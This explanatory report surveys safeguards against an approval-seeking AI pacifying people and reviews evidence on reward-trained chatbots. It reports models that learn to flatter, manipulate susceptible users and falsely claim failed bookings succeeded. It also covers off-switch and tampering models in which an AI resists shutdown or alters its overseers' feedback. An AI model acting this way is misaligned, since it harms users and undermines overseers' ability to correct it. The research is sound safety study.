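A quantiliser does only about as well as the top 1% of ordinary behaviour. It could run a good hospital, but it couldn't cure a disease by a method that no human would ever try. Lowering q allows better actions but weakens the guarantee, and with a q of one in a million, the bound would permit a disaster every time.

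The guarantee also weakens with use. If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, then 10,000 independent decisions have about a 63% chance of at least one. Similarly, if the AI quantilises each step of a three-step plan separately, dividing by 0.01 three times raises the limit on the risk from one in a million to 100%. It would have to quantilise whole plans instead, which requires knowing how likely a person would be to carry out each one.

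Quantilisers are also only as safe as ordinary behaviour. Hardly anyone wires up other people's brains, so a quantiliser would hardly ever do it. But if one carer in a hundred sedates a difficult patient, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 might do so every time. In the pleasure and autonomy example, if ordinary actions lead to values of p spread evenly between 5 and 30, the quantiliser chooses a value just under 30, and V rises to about 7.65. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 100, it chooses values above 99, and V averages only about 3.6.

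### Satisficing and bounded utility

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. In the example, its designers might ask for p of at least 50. If the AI gradually raised p and took the first acceptable option, it would stop at 50, where V is highest. But the rule doesn't require it to search in that order. If it chose at random between 50 and 100, it would have a 20% chance of making people worse off than they were at the start.

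Kwa and colleagues suggest that a random choice among the options above a threshold could model satisficing, so their theorems apply to it. When errors are heavy-tailed, a satisficer with a modest threshold gains something, but one with a very high threshold does no better than chance. To be safe, designers therefore have to settle for less than the AI could achieve and know how much less to settle for.

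Another danger is that some part of the AI may still be optimising. Arbital gives the example of a satisficer in which the component that suggests plans also tries to save disk space. That component might propose flooding the workplace because the plan is shorter to write down, and the satisficer would accept it because flooding would certainly fill the cauldron. A satisficer might also accept building a maximiser as a good enough way to do the job.

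Bounded utility caps the score instead. If the AI gets no credit for raising p above 50, it has no reason to drive autonomy towards zero, at least if it can be sure of reaching 50. If the result might fall 20 units short, the AI will aim for 70. It may never stop taking precautions if small doubts always remain. For example, an AI that scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise will still fetch more water to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

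A limit on the score also makes the AI ignore differences that matter. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading AI with limited rewards, which would have no reason to care whether a loss was large or ruinous. A cap on how much of each person's pleasure counts has the same drawback.

### Preparing for the worst

An AI could also evaluate each action under several possible versions of V and choose the one with the best worst-case result. How well this works depends on which versions it considers.

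Suppose the AI knows that V is ln p + w ln a but knows only that w lies between 0.5 and 2. When it considers raising p, the worst case is w = 2, where autonomy matters most, so it plans for that and stops at p = 33.3. If w is really 1, V rises from 6.80 to 7.71, nearly nine-tenths of the possible gain. Giving up the rest seems worthwhile to protect against a serious mistake.

But if the AI also considers the possibility that only autonomy matters, any increase in p could be a loss, so it does nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach the same result in their model. If people can't rule out that an AI would sacrifice any amount of something they value for a tiny gain in its score, the safest policy is to switch it off at once, which guarantees no harm and no benefit. At the other extreme, if none of the versions the AI considers includes autonomy, preparing for the worst gives people no protection.

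### Exact objectives and systems that don't maximise

None of these results applies to an objective that is exactly right. If the AI in the example maximised V itself, it would move to p = 50 and stay there. The theorems also don't prove that every slight mistake ends in disaster. Skalse and colleagues note that nobody has rigorously established the claim, made by Bostrom and others, that an AI's tendency to seek power could make even a small mistake in its objective catastrophic.

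The models are also much simpler than the world. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) observes that the existing papers on Goodhart's law, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, don't directly ask which models would be informative about human extinction. They don't ask this about pacification either. Nobody knows how far a powerful AI would have to reduce people's autonomy to make them happier, so the trade-off p + a = 100 is only an assumption. If happiness and autonomy mostly went together, as they often do in ordinary life, an AI that optimised only for people's happiness might leave them a good deal of freedom.

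Most of the theorems also don't apply to a system that doesn't search for the highest score. An AI that learned to act by imitating people would have no particular tendency towards extremes, because the people it imitated seldom go to them. But the search can also happen outside the AI. In best-of-n sampling, the language model never changes and doesn't search for a high score, yet picking the response with the highest proxy score out of thousands can still make the result worse by the gold standard. In reinforcement learning, the training process does the searching, so a model that maximises nothing when people use it may still have habits that training selected because they scored well on a proxy.

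## What systems trained on human approval do

No existing AI can hold people in permanent pleasure or rewrite their desires at will. But developers already train many language models to give responses that people like. This could lead towards pacification, but only if people approved of some things that are bad for them, training led models to provide those things, and people's judgement shifted so that they kept approving. There is now some evidence on all three conditions.

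### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call such excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which rate each response for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the new signal, along with changes to memory and other things, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy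 under control.

A small change in weights can be enough. Suppose a man tells the chatbot he is about to quit his job in a rage. An honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If the thumbs signal counts half as much as the main one, the honest reply wins by 10 to 9.5. If it counts 0.7 times as much, the flattering reply wins by 11.3 to 10.8. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't given the real weights.)

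OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The model did well on standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured things like thumbs-up clicks, which OpenAI had just trained the model to get more of.

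Since then, OpenAI has said it will test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to testers' impressions, and hold back a model that behaves badly even if its metrics look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is the best evidence from a widely used product that training can produce responses that people approve of but that aren't good for them. However, OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. User feedback, which OpenAI monitored in the two days after the release, also helped the company notice the problem.

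### Training on simulated users

Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had studied the effect of thumbs-up training on its own. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users gave each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model to make the approved responses more likely and the others less likely, and repeated the process.

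The model learned a different harmful behaviour in each of four settings. As a therapy chatbot, it learned to encourage simulated users who said they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft. When users wanted to book a trip and the booking tool secretly failed, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the dangers. When they raised politics, it learned to agree with them, however extreme their views. The original model had done little of this apart from agreeing about politics and giving some bad advice, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

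Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment tests whether a model learns to exploit such users, not whether real people would reward it. The most worrying result came when they made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged their worst impulses, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

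Suppose susceptible users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of good advice 20% of the time, while other users approve of good advice 90% of the time and of encouragement 10% of the time. If a system can tell the two groups apart, training on approval favours encouraging the susceptible users and giving the others good advice.

| What the model does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
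| Gives everyone good advice | 88.6% |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 90% |

A model that gives everyone good advice already gets nearly the highest score. Telling the two groups apart adds only 1.4 percentage points, all from the people the model harms.

Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved models' test scores, but those models still encouraged harmful behaviour. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its success but learned to talk people out of their trips.

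Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even when that reasoning included a plan to manipulate them. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer, so the model may have learned to produce excuses along with the behaviour, even though its reasoning sounds like the paternalism people fear from a friendly AI.

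The same problems appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues didn't use real people, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite a 2024 study by Wen and co-authors that did. In that study, training on human feedback led language models to convince evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. A paid evaluator is harder to manipulate than a user, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

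### Recommender systems

Before chatbots were common, researchers worried about this problem in recommender systems, which choose posts or videos for people. A system scored on clicks could raise its score by learning what someone likes or by changing what they like. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll and co-authors, proposes estimating, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change people's preferences.

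The method learns from people's behaviour how their preferences develop. Designers then decide which changes count as safe and penalise the recommender for causing others. In the paper's experiments, recommenders with the penalty kept changes in people's preferences significantly closer to the safe ones than recommenders without it did. The method's estimates also ranked the recommenders in the same order as the true values did.

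Carroll and co-authors could make that comparison because they knew the true values in their test. Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so the method has to infer them from the person's choices, using assumptions about how preferences lead to choices. The paper shows that a recommender can have an incentive to change people's preferences, and that designers can reduce the effect. It doesn't measure how much any real recommender has changed its users' preferences.

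### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

Training on people's approval after one conversation would be less risky if that approval predicted how they would feel a month later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) reports a test of this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it act anywhere from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The warmest versions joked, confided in people and claimed to have feelings. Each participant was randomly assigned one version.

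After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. They found both about equally helpful throughout. A developer who relied on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people would like a warm chatbot a month later.

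However, people's attachment grew while their enjoyment faded. Participants reported more sadness each week when their conversations ended, especially with the warm versions. Those who had talked to a warm version also scored about 6 points higher on interest in seeking AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the distinction neuroscientists draw between wanting and liking. The comparison is suggestive, but sadness at the end of a conversation is a rough measure of wanting, and most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

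About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. The evidence for that estimate is fairly weak because it is barely statistically significant. Another 45% of participants came to both like and want the chatbot more.

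A month with a warm version of the chatbot had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. It improved their mood slightly just after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over time. People who talked about their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Those who discussed politics did better than a separate group who had used the chatbot only once, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to those two groups. These results give little reason to think the chatbot made people worse off, but they show that attachment can grow without any lasting benefit.

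Making the chatbot warmer improved its ratings up to a point, but people preferred a moderately warm version to the warmest one. On warmth, at least, a developer who followed people's approval would stop short of the extreme. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones were warmer, though the typical 2025 model was still a little less warm than people liked best.

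A trial by MIT and OpenAI found less cause for concern. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, by text or in a neutral or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Their paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

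People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use might have made them lonelier, or lonely people might have used the chatbot more, and the trial can't distinguish the two. OpenAI warned in its summary that such links weren't causal. It also reported, based on an earlier version of the analysis, that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, but the revised paper no longer supports that finding.

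Kirk and colleagues' study had twice as many participants and changed the chatbot's personality much more, which may be why it found effects that this one missed. Neither study tests whether training on human approval produces behavior that people approve of but that doesn't benefit them, since the researchers chose how the chatbots behaved.

### Flattering advice

A chatbot might also affect how people judge themselves. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared advice from 11 leading models with advice from people. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

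For one of these comparisons, Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong. On average, the models' replies cleared the writer of fault in 51% of cases. Reddit users can be wrong about morals, but a model that takes the writer's side in half of such cases is probably too lenient.

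The researchers then tested how flattering advice affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read either a flattering or a more critical reply. In another, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

| After flattering advice, compared with critical advice | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
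|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the advice's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the flattery affected willingness to make amends just as strongly when the chatbot used a neutral, machine-like tone or when participants knew the advice came from an AI.

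These experiments are the strongest evidence that an approval-seeking AI could shift the judgement of the people who rate it. If a chatbot persuades a woman that she was right in an argument with her sister when she wasn't, she may give it a high rating as a result. Training on that rating would reward the persuasion.

However, the participants' own conflicts were chosen to be ambiguous, so some of those who came away feeling more justified may have been right. The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised. They also don't show that training on approval made the 11 models sycophantic, although Cheng and colleagues argue that such training rewards sycophancy.

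### How people rate conversations that disempower them

To see what happens outside experiments, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, they had a language model classify the conversations by whether they could lead people to believe false things, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their own values.

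Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

People usually asked for this kind of help. Some described elaborate plots against them and asked whether they were crazy, and the AI told them their suspicions were confirmed. Others asked for the exact words to send to someone they were dating, sent them, and came back for the next message. A few later regretted it and said the messages hadn't sounded like them.

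Sharma and colleagues looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower people received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that someone had actually acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. People can therefore sometimes recognise the harm and reflect it in their ratings.

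They seem much less able to do this when the AI has changed their beliefs. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs still received above-average ratings, and most of these users expressed no regret. In Sharma and colleagues' examples, some had ended relationships or lost money because of these beliefs. Their approval isn't evidence that the AI helped them, for much the same reason that a wirehead's approval wouldn't be evidence that wireheading was good for her.

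An important limitation of the ratings is that users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Some may have wanted to hand over a decision, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else isn't always harmful. The share of rated conversations that were flagged rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't say whether the models, the users or the choice of what to rate had changed.

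Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would make the problem worse. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from a model and generated 32 replies to each. A preference model (another name for a reward model) then selected the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large groups. The share of selected replies that were disempowering changed little as the groups grew.

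This result counts against the idea that training on human preferences always pushes a model towards exploiting people. Williams and colleagues rewarded only the approval of simulated users in their main experiments, whereas this preference model's training also favoured honest and harmless replies. The preference model still sometimes scored a disempowering reply above a better one, so it didn't reliably protect people.

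### Profit, passivity and planning

Commercial incentives might explain much of this behaviour even if benevolence itself isn't dangerous. A company makes more money if people keep coming back, and Cheng and colleagues point out that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy while it attracts users. If profit were the whole explanation, a charity could safely train a chatbot to please people.

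Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate simulated users even though nobody made any money from them. A charity that trained a counselling chatbot on its clients' ratings would run the same risk, however kind its staff were. Profit better explains why a company might choose user approval as a training signal, or keep using it after learning that it encourages manipulation. A company won't always do that, since OpenAI withdrew an update that its trial users had liked, though it may have been protecting its reputation as well as its users.

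Most of the harmful behaviour in these studies doesn't make people passive. The GPT-4o update encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, the simulated therapy users were encouraged to steal and take drugs, and some Claude users confronted relatives over imaginary plots. A model trained on approval will tend to support whatever someone already wants to do, and many people don't want to be passive. The closest thing to pacification is the small group of Claude users who relied on the AI for everyday decisions, including whether to shower or eat first. They had become dependent on it, but many were in distress rather than content.

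These studies also did not show an AI planning to make people easier to please. Williams and colleagues' main experiments rewarded conversations of only one or two turns, so their model could learn to manipulate people without planning further ahead. An AI that changed people's desires to gain more approval later would have to accept less approval now. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harmful behaviour. A more reliable version of that experiment could use simulated users who at first dislike being discouraged from doing things for themselves but gradually come to expect less of life. If the model learned to accept their early disapproval, it would be the first direct evidence of an AI making people easier to satisfy in order to gain more approval later.

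## Which safeguards would stop it

A safeguard against pacification has to work before the AI acts, because people whom an AI has made content are unlikely to complain. Quantilisers limit how far an AI departs from ordinary behaviour, and impact penalties limit how much it changes the world. Other proposals change the AI's goals or who makes the final decision. A complete safeguard would have to prevent permanent pleasure, rewritten desires and suspension, but several of these proposals prevent only one or two of them.

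### Uncertainty about what people want

Designers could build an AI that is uncertain about what people want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. Only the human knows this, so the robot has to learn about it from what she does. The robot doesn't adopt her desires as its own. For example, if it sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for her rather than to want coffee itself.

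The human also has a reason to teach the robot her preferences. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she likes paperclips slightly better. If she makes two paperclips, a robot with no other information will conclude that she strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, her own two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states more generally that her best action depends on what the robot currently believes as well as on θ.

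For a friendly AI, θ, the human preferences it has to learn, would include whether people want permanent bliss. An AI that wasn't sure would have a reason to find out before imposing it on anyone.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to shutdown. A robot has a plan but doesn't know U, the plan's value to the human. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The value is 0 if the robot is off.

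Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the human knows which case she is in, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. In general, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is the smaller of two quantities:

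E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)

Here the two values are 6 and 8, so the advantage of waiting is 6. The robot accepts the switch because the person uses it only when the plan is bad for her, and the robot is trying to do what is good for her. If the switch worked at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two choices.

The argument assumes she always decides correctly. The next table uses the same two payoffs to show what happens if she sometimes chooses wrongly.

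| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, if she never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

The more confident a robot is about what a person wants, the fewer of that person's mistakes it will tolerate before it stops deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly notes that a robot has less reason to defer to a person if it is too certain of what she wants and knows that she is irrational.

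This is a serious weakness when the plan is permanent bliss. The surveys about Nozick's experience machine suggest that status quo bias explains some of the refusals to plug in. An AI that knew about these surveys could attribute a woman's refusal to bias and treat her like the toddler.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by assuming she allows a plan worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. If β is 10, she allows the plan worth 10 about 73% of the time and the plan worth −20 about 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth 3.4 in the original example, which is still more than the alternatives are worth.

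Designers could keep the AI humble by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. But that makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The human is also the robot's only source of information about what she wants in this game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself. A superintelligence would have plenty of other sources, such as her diaries or a detailed model of her brain.

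Private information causes trouble even if the human is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. The four combinations are equally likely.

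| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to say yes only when she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which raises the average to 1.75. She loses a little when old code fails harmlessly on version 2.0, but gains more when it works on version 1.0.

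Garber and colleagues prove that if one player knows everything the other knows, that player can make all the decisions without any loss. So in this model, an AI that knew everything people know would have no reason to consult them. Giving people more information doesn't reliably help, because it can make the AI defer to them less. They also cite earlier work in which an AI that shares a human's goals still has a reason to tamper with what she observes.

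In principle, uncertainty guards against all three kinds of pacification. An AI that knows it might be wrong about putting people in jars, giving them new desires or keeping them in vaults has a reason to ask them first. This safeguard fails if the AI becomes too sure of itself or thinks people have poor judgment.

### Altering the person who decides

This safeguard also fails if the AI can alter the person it asks. In the case where waiting is worth 6, suppose the AI can first change the woman so that she is certain to value the plan at 10. If it scores the result by the desires she has afterwards, altering her is worth 10, so it will alter her unless doing so lowers the score by more than 4.

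If the AI scores the result by her original desires, it gains nothing by changing them. After the change, she would say yes to the bad plan as well as the good one, so the expected value falls back to −2. The AI does better to leave her alone and ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ, which represents what the human wants, as static, so nothing the robot does in their original game can change it. This simplification is reasonable for a household robot, but it leaves out the reason to worry about a friendly AI, which is that it could change what people want.

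### Removing the reason to tamper

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, defines feedback tampering as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study it with causal influence diagrams. These are drawings in which arrows run from the AI's decisions, through the things it can affect, to its rewards. An AI can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path from a decision to a reward. If designers can remove every such path through people's feedback, they remove the reason to manipulate it. (The existence of a path shows only that there might be a reason.)

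The paper's main example is a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the AI's settings wrongly reward rocks. The user corrects the settings if the AI visits her, and the AI can also edit them itself. The AI's behavior depends on how it scores possible futures.

| How the AI scores the future | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will actually receive | Edits the settings to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
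| By its present settings, knowing that new settings would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present settings, ignoring the possibility that they will change | Doesn't avoid the user or edit the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| By what the user really wants, which it has to learn from her | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |
| By the settings she would have chosen if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy | Predicts that she would have rewarded diamonds, and collects them |

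The second design, an AI that values its present objective, has no incentive to falsify that objective, but it also resists correction. The last three designs behave well in the grid, but Everitt and colleagues show that they depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

One assumption is that the thing the AI might tamper with has no direct effect on the rest of the world. This may be nearly true of a computer setting, but people's desires affect what they do. Suppose an AI scores the future by a woman's original wish for a clean house. If it makes her love cleaning, she will clean more, and the future will score better by that wish. The AI then has a reason to change her desires even though it gives the new ones no weight.

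An AI that learns what people really want from their feedback needs to know how the two are related. Nobody can directly observe what people really want, so the AI can't learn this relation from experience, and its designers have to supply it. Designers usually assume that people choose roughly rationally, which doesn't describe someone whose answers the AI has corrupted. Everitt and colleagues add that an incentive to learn people's preferences can be dangerous, since an AI might forcibly interrogate people to find them out.

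*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) deals with the clean house example more directly. It calls part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what they want it to be like and if deliberate influence could easily do harm. Someone's political beliefs might be an example. The AI gets no credit for any effect that runs through the delicate part. It scores each action by how well everything else would turn out if people's desires developed as they would have under some default action.

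In that imagined future, the woman never comes to love cleaning, so the AI gets no credit for the extra cleaning she does. Like the natural shifts reward, this removes the gain from rewriting desires in the ten-period example.

In a simple experiment, an AI has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short one. An ordinary AI pushes him into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific AI takes the long path, because it gets no credit for anything it gains by moving him. In another version, the AI sometimes acts at random, and if it knocks him into the river that way, it then takes the short path.

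So the AI has no reason to push him in, but it also has no reason to avoid doing so by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need a further assumption, stability, which means that the delicate part of the world can withstand influence that isn't aimed at changing it. They tested their method on a simulated recommender system in which people become more interested in whatever it shows them. The method slowed the drift in people's preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed people's tastes, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed people the same topics more often.

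The AI also needs a default to compare with and a good model of how people would change under that default. Experiments alone generally can't supply that model for effects over more than one step.

With a good default, this is a promising way to stop an AI from deliberately rewriting people's desires. It offers little protection against keeping brains in jars if the AI's objective is pleasure, because stimulating a brain can raise pleasure without changing any desire. Designers could declare people's moods delicate too, but then the AI would get no credit for cheering anyone up. The safeguard also doesn't prevent suspension, since an AI can put people to sleep without changing their desires.

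### Coherent extrapolated volition

Some changes of mind are improvements, and an AI could try to anticipate those. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A wouldn't help him. He would have asked for box B if he had known.

Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating everyone's wishes in a similar way. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. He asks how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, how much they contradict each other, and how hard they would be to explain to that person today. If the results are too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

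Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also suggests that it should be easier for extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The same rule would make it hard to justify wireheading people now on the grounds that their distant future selves might approve.

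But he weakens this protection later in the same essay. He wants extrapolated humanity to be able to replace the whole system, so he would include such rules at the start only if they didn't make replacement too difficult. People who knew more and thought longer might therefore remove the rules and choose bliss.

If extrapolated humanity did choose wireheading, it might be right, and a hedonist would say it had overcome an old prejudice. But it might also agree on something awful. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of extrapolated humanity turned out to be selfish, they might disenfranchise the other 20%. He also mentions a future in which everyone is "uploaded", meaning copied into a computer, whether they like it or not. He refuses to guard against such results with a list of rights because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong, and because he thinks imposing his own list would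 amount to taking over the world.

He sets a stricter rule for people than for a powerful AI. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that, because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. The exception for AI is large, since it allows the AI to act on what a woman would want while she is telling it to stop.

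The last protection is a person he calls the Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Under his proposal, the programmers may switch the AI off but not steer it, and they get about three attempts in all. But a good future might also look horrifying. Many Americans in 1800 would have recoiled from the America of 2000, including some who wanted to abolish slavery.

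Suppose 90% of the outcomes such a system proposed would be good, and a judge rejected 95% of the bad ones but also half of the good ones because they looked strange. He would reject about 55% of all the proposed outcomes. About five in six of the rejected outcomes would have been good, but only about 1% of the approved ones would be bad. That is a reasonable trade-off if humanity is no worse off after a rejection, as Yudkowsky expects. But the judge would need to see the outcome accurately, and he would have to rely on the AI to show it to him.

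### Keeping people powerful

An AI could instead try to preserve people's power to choose, often called empowerment, without deciding what they should choose. One common measure of empowerment is how much information a person's actions can carry about what happens next. If each action has only one possible result, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about. Someone who can bring about 16 results has 4 bits of empowerment, and someone who can bring about only one has zero.

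A woman in a jar or a vault can do almost nothing, so this objective rules out both. It protects less against rewriting her desires because, as with Sen's standard, a count of her options wouldn't fall if she stopped wanting to use them.

An AI could also maximize the objective in harmful or pointless ways. It could give her a console that displays a million different patterns of light, which would score about 20 bits, twice as much as a life with a thousand meaningfully different futures. It might also discourage her from having a child or moving abroad, because a serious commitment closes off other possibilities. And if it measured only her power, it could increase that power at everybody else's expense.

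*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) considers whether a robot with this kind of objective would let people stop it. The robot can enable one button that pauses it and another that destroys it. Each enabled button adds 1 to the human's power because it gives her another choice. But her baseline power is y while the robot helps her and only x once it has stopped.

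Suppose the destroy button is the only button, and the robot adds up her power over time, with each step counting nine-tenths as much as the one before. If she presses an enabled button with probability q at each step, the robot should enable it only if q(y − x) is less than 1/9, where y − x is how much the robot's help adds to her power. If its help adds 6, q has to be below about 1.9%, and if it adds 600, below about 0.02%. So the more the robot helps her, the more reason it has to keep her from destroying it.

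### What developers write

Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, its model Claude should consider people's long-term flourishing as well as what they want at the moment. Claude should avoid flattery, and it shouldn't encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their interest, though reliance they would endorse on reflection is acceptable. It should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and avoid being paternalistic.

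OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also tells them not to flatter people. A revision in October 2025 added guidance that supports users' ties to the wider world and discourages language that could isolate them or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

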